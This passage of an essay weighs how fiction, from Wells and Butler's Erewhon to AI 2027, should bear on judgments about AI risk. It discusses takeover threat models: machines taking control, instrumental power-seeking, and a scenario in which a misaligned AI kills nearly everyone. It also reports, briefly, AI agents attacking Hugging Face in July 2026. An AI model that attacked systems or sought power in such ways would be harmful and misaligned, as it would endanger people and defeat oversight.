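Thought experiments are also easier to vary than novels. Parfit could leave his traveller alive on Earth, change nothing else and ask whether the reader's opinion had changed, whereas a novelist who left the old Perry alive would have to rewrite much of the story.

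### "That's just science fiction"

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a risk because it has appeared in a film. Novelists have written about so many possible disasters that a danger's appearance in fiction is little evidence of whether it is real. If stories had covered 90% of the dangers that later proved real and 90% of those that didn't, learning that a danger had appeared in a story shouldn't change its odds.

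H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in *The World Set Free* (1914), more than thirty years before anyone built one. He got many details wrong. In the novel, the bombs keep exploding for days and airmen drop them by hand. The physicist Leo Szilard read the book in 1932 and later recalled regarding it only as fiction. The next year he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. He tried to keep his patent secret because, he said, he knew from Wells what it would mean.

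Szilard's testimony fits Dai's account well. Wells gave him a consequence to worry about, and he had reason from physics to think it possible. Wells is a convenient example because his bombs came true. But even if atomic bombs had proved impossible, their appearance in a novel would not have been a good reason to reject the idea in 1932.

Scholars have a professional motive for making this mistake. Hanson suggests in *The Economics of Science Fiction* that academics avoid discussing the more distant future to distinguish themselves from the "sloppy wishful thinkers" who seem to dominate the subject. If careful people stay away for that reason, the discussion becomes sloppier, which gives other careful people more reason to stay away.

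Yudkowsky also warns against giving real events too little weight. People can read about the fall of Rome as if it were a novel, so he tries to remember history as though he had lived through it. He says he would need to remember being a thousand peasants for every ruler, because history books mostly describe rulers. History is better evidence than fiction because it happened, but nobody has lived through the arrival of machines cleverer than people. Anyone who uses history to discuss AI therefore still has to explain why the cases are alike.

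### Heffernan's charge

The literary scholar Teresa Heffernan thinks that fear of superintelligent machines is a case of reading fiction literally. In *Orga is not Mecha* (2023), she points out that Turing listed Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) in the bibliography of his 1950 paper on machine intelligence. The following year, Turing wrote that people should expect machines to take control, as Butler had described.

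In Butler's novel *Erewhon*, the citizens fear that machines are evolving and destroy every invention of the previous 271 years. Butler explained that he was mocking a misleading analogy between living things and machines. Heffernan thinks Turing missed the joke, Good made the same mistake, and the AI industry has cited fiction in place of scientific evidence ever since. She also sees the fear of rogue machines as a psychological displacement that lets people in the industry avoid facing the environmental and social damage their own companies do.

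There is good documentary evidence that Turing had read Butler, but less evidence that his prediction depended on *Erewhon*. In the passage Heffernan quotes, Turing argues that machines wouldn't die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He mentions the novel at the end as a comparison. Good recommended taking science fiction seriously, but in 1959 he had made his argument about an intelligence explosion without citing any.

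Even if Turing had taken the whole idea from Butler, its origin wouldn't settle whether it was true. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail. Chemists accept the structure because it explains their experiments, and they would have rejected it if it hadn't.

The origin of a belief does matter when nothing else supports it. Someone who fears AI only because of a film should become less confident on realising this. Agreement also counts for less when it comes from one source, so a thousand people who all got their fear from *The Terminator* provide hardly more evidence than one. Heffernan's criticism is fair of these people, and of researchers who treat HAL as a goal without asking what Kubrick was doing.

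Her use of Butler is also weak, because a novelist's joke can't show that machines won't take control any more than a novel can show that they will. The analogy between evolution and engineering may be as bad as Butler thought, but that depends on how machines develop, and he knew only nineteenth-century machines.

Displacement doesn't settle the question either, because the danger may be real even if executives find it more comfortable to discuss extinction than electricity use. People can also take both problems seriously. Some of the evidence about misaligned systems now comes from their actual behavior, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. The attack doesn't show that AI will cause human extinction, but the reasons to worry about it don't depend on fiction such as *Erewhon*.

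Grba's criticism of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is more useful because it addresses a mechanism. Grba sees no reason why software built to pursue a fixed goal would adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. Bostrom's argument doesn't require this, since a machine could seek power as a means to almost any goal, just as people with very different plans all find money useful. We need experiments, rather than the history of the novel, to find out whether real systems will reason like this.

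### *AI 2027* as a story

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is hard to classify. It narrates the following few years month by month, as a fictional company, OpenBrain, uses its AI systems to speed up its own research. Chinese spies steal one of the systems. A later one turns out to be misaligned, and somebody leaks the news to the press. The story then has two endings, one in which the company races ahead and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone, and another in which the company slows down and people survive.

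The project involved work that novelists rarely do. It published separate forecasts of computing power, timing and other quantities behind the plot, with ranges of uncertainty. It also ran exercises in which people played governments and companies, and asked many experts for criticism. So the project includes probabilities, though the narrative can't show most of them.

The narrative still has the weakness of any detailed plot. Its spies, leak and fateful choice between two courses would suit a thriller, and good-story bias is a reason to check whether they were included because they are likely. Two endings are better than one, but readers may conclude that the future has only two branches and that the choice between them will be obvious when it comes.

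The title causes a related misunderstanding, because someone who remembers only the title will take the forecast to be much more confident than it was. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, and his colleagues have explained that 2027 was their single most likely year and that their median estimates were later. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might give 10% to the years before 2027, 20% to 2027 itself, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and smaller amounts to each year after that. The most likely year is then 2027, but the total doesn't pass 50% until 2029, and there is an 80% chance that 2027 is the wrong year.

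Detail also makes a scenario easier to check. A general warning that AI may become dangerous is consistent with almost any turn of events, whereas critics can compare a month-by-month account with the news. Writing such an account can also expose gaps in the authors' reasoning, since they have to explain how each month leads to the next. These benefits depend on readers treating the narrative as one path among many and going on to the forecasts behind it, rather than learning about AI from the plot alone, much as they would from a film.

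### Whose stories people know

As Dillon suspected, the stories AI researchers mention most seem to come from a narrow group of authors, mainly white Anglo-American men. One of the most influential plots, a revolt of manufactured workers, came from Prague, but most English-speaking audiences know it through Hollywood.

Relying on a narrow group of authors is like relying on a bad survey sample. If any two authors' answers to a question have a correlation of 0.5, the average of fifty answers is about as precise as the average of two independent ones, since 50/(1 + 49 × 0.5) is roughly 2. Authors who grew up with the same magazines, films and Cold War fears may easily be that much alike, and if they are, someone who has read fifty of their novels will overestimate how much they have learned about the question.

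Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal drew their earlier list of hopes and fears from English-language stories, but widened the search in *Imagining AI* (2023). The book collects essays on how people in many parts of the world picture intelligent machines, including chapters on the Polish writer Stanisław Lem and the Indian film-maker Satyajit Ray, who also wrote stories about robots. The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane writes about what she calls the algorithmic colonisation of Africa by foreign companies that bring in systems designed elsewhere. Someone who began with her essay would ask who controls the technology and whom it serves long before asking whether it might become conscious.

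Collecting more stories has its own difficulties. Heffernan complained that Cave and Dihal's earlier work, which sorted some 300 narratives into broad categories, lost the history and culture behind each one and mixed fiction with nonfiction. A book with a chapter for each country can also mislead if readers take one novelist to speak for a nation.

A wider range of authors helps with insight more than with evidence. Readers who add Lem and Ray to Asimov will have more possibilities to consider and may notice assumptions that the familiar stories share. But even a perfect sample of the world's novelists would show only what novelists imagine and how often, which could differ greatly from how likely those things are to happen.
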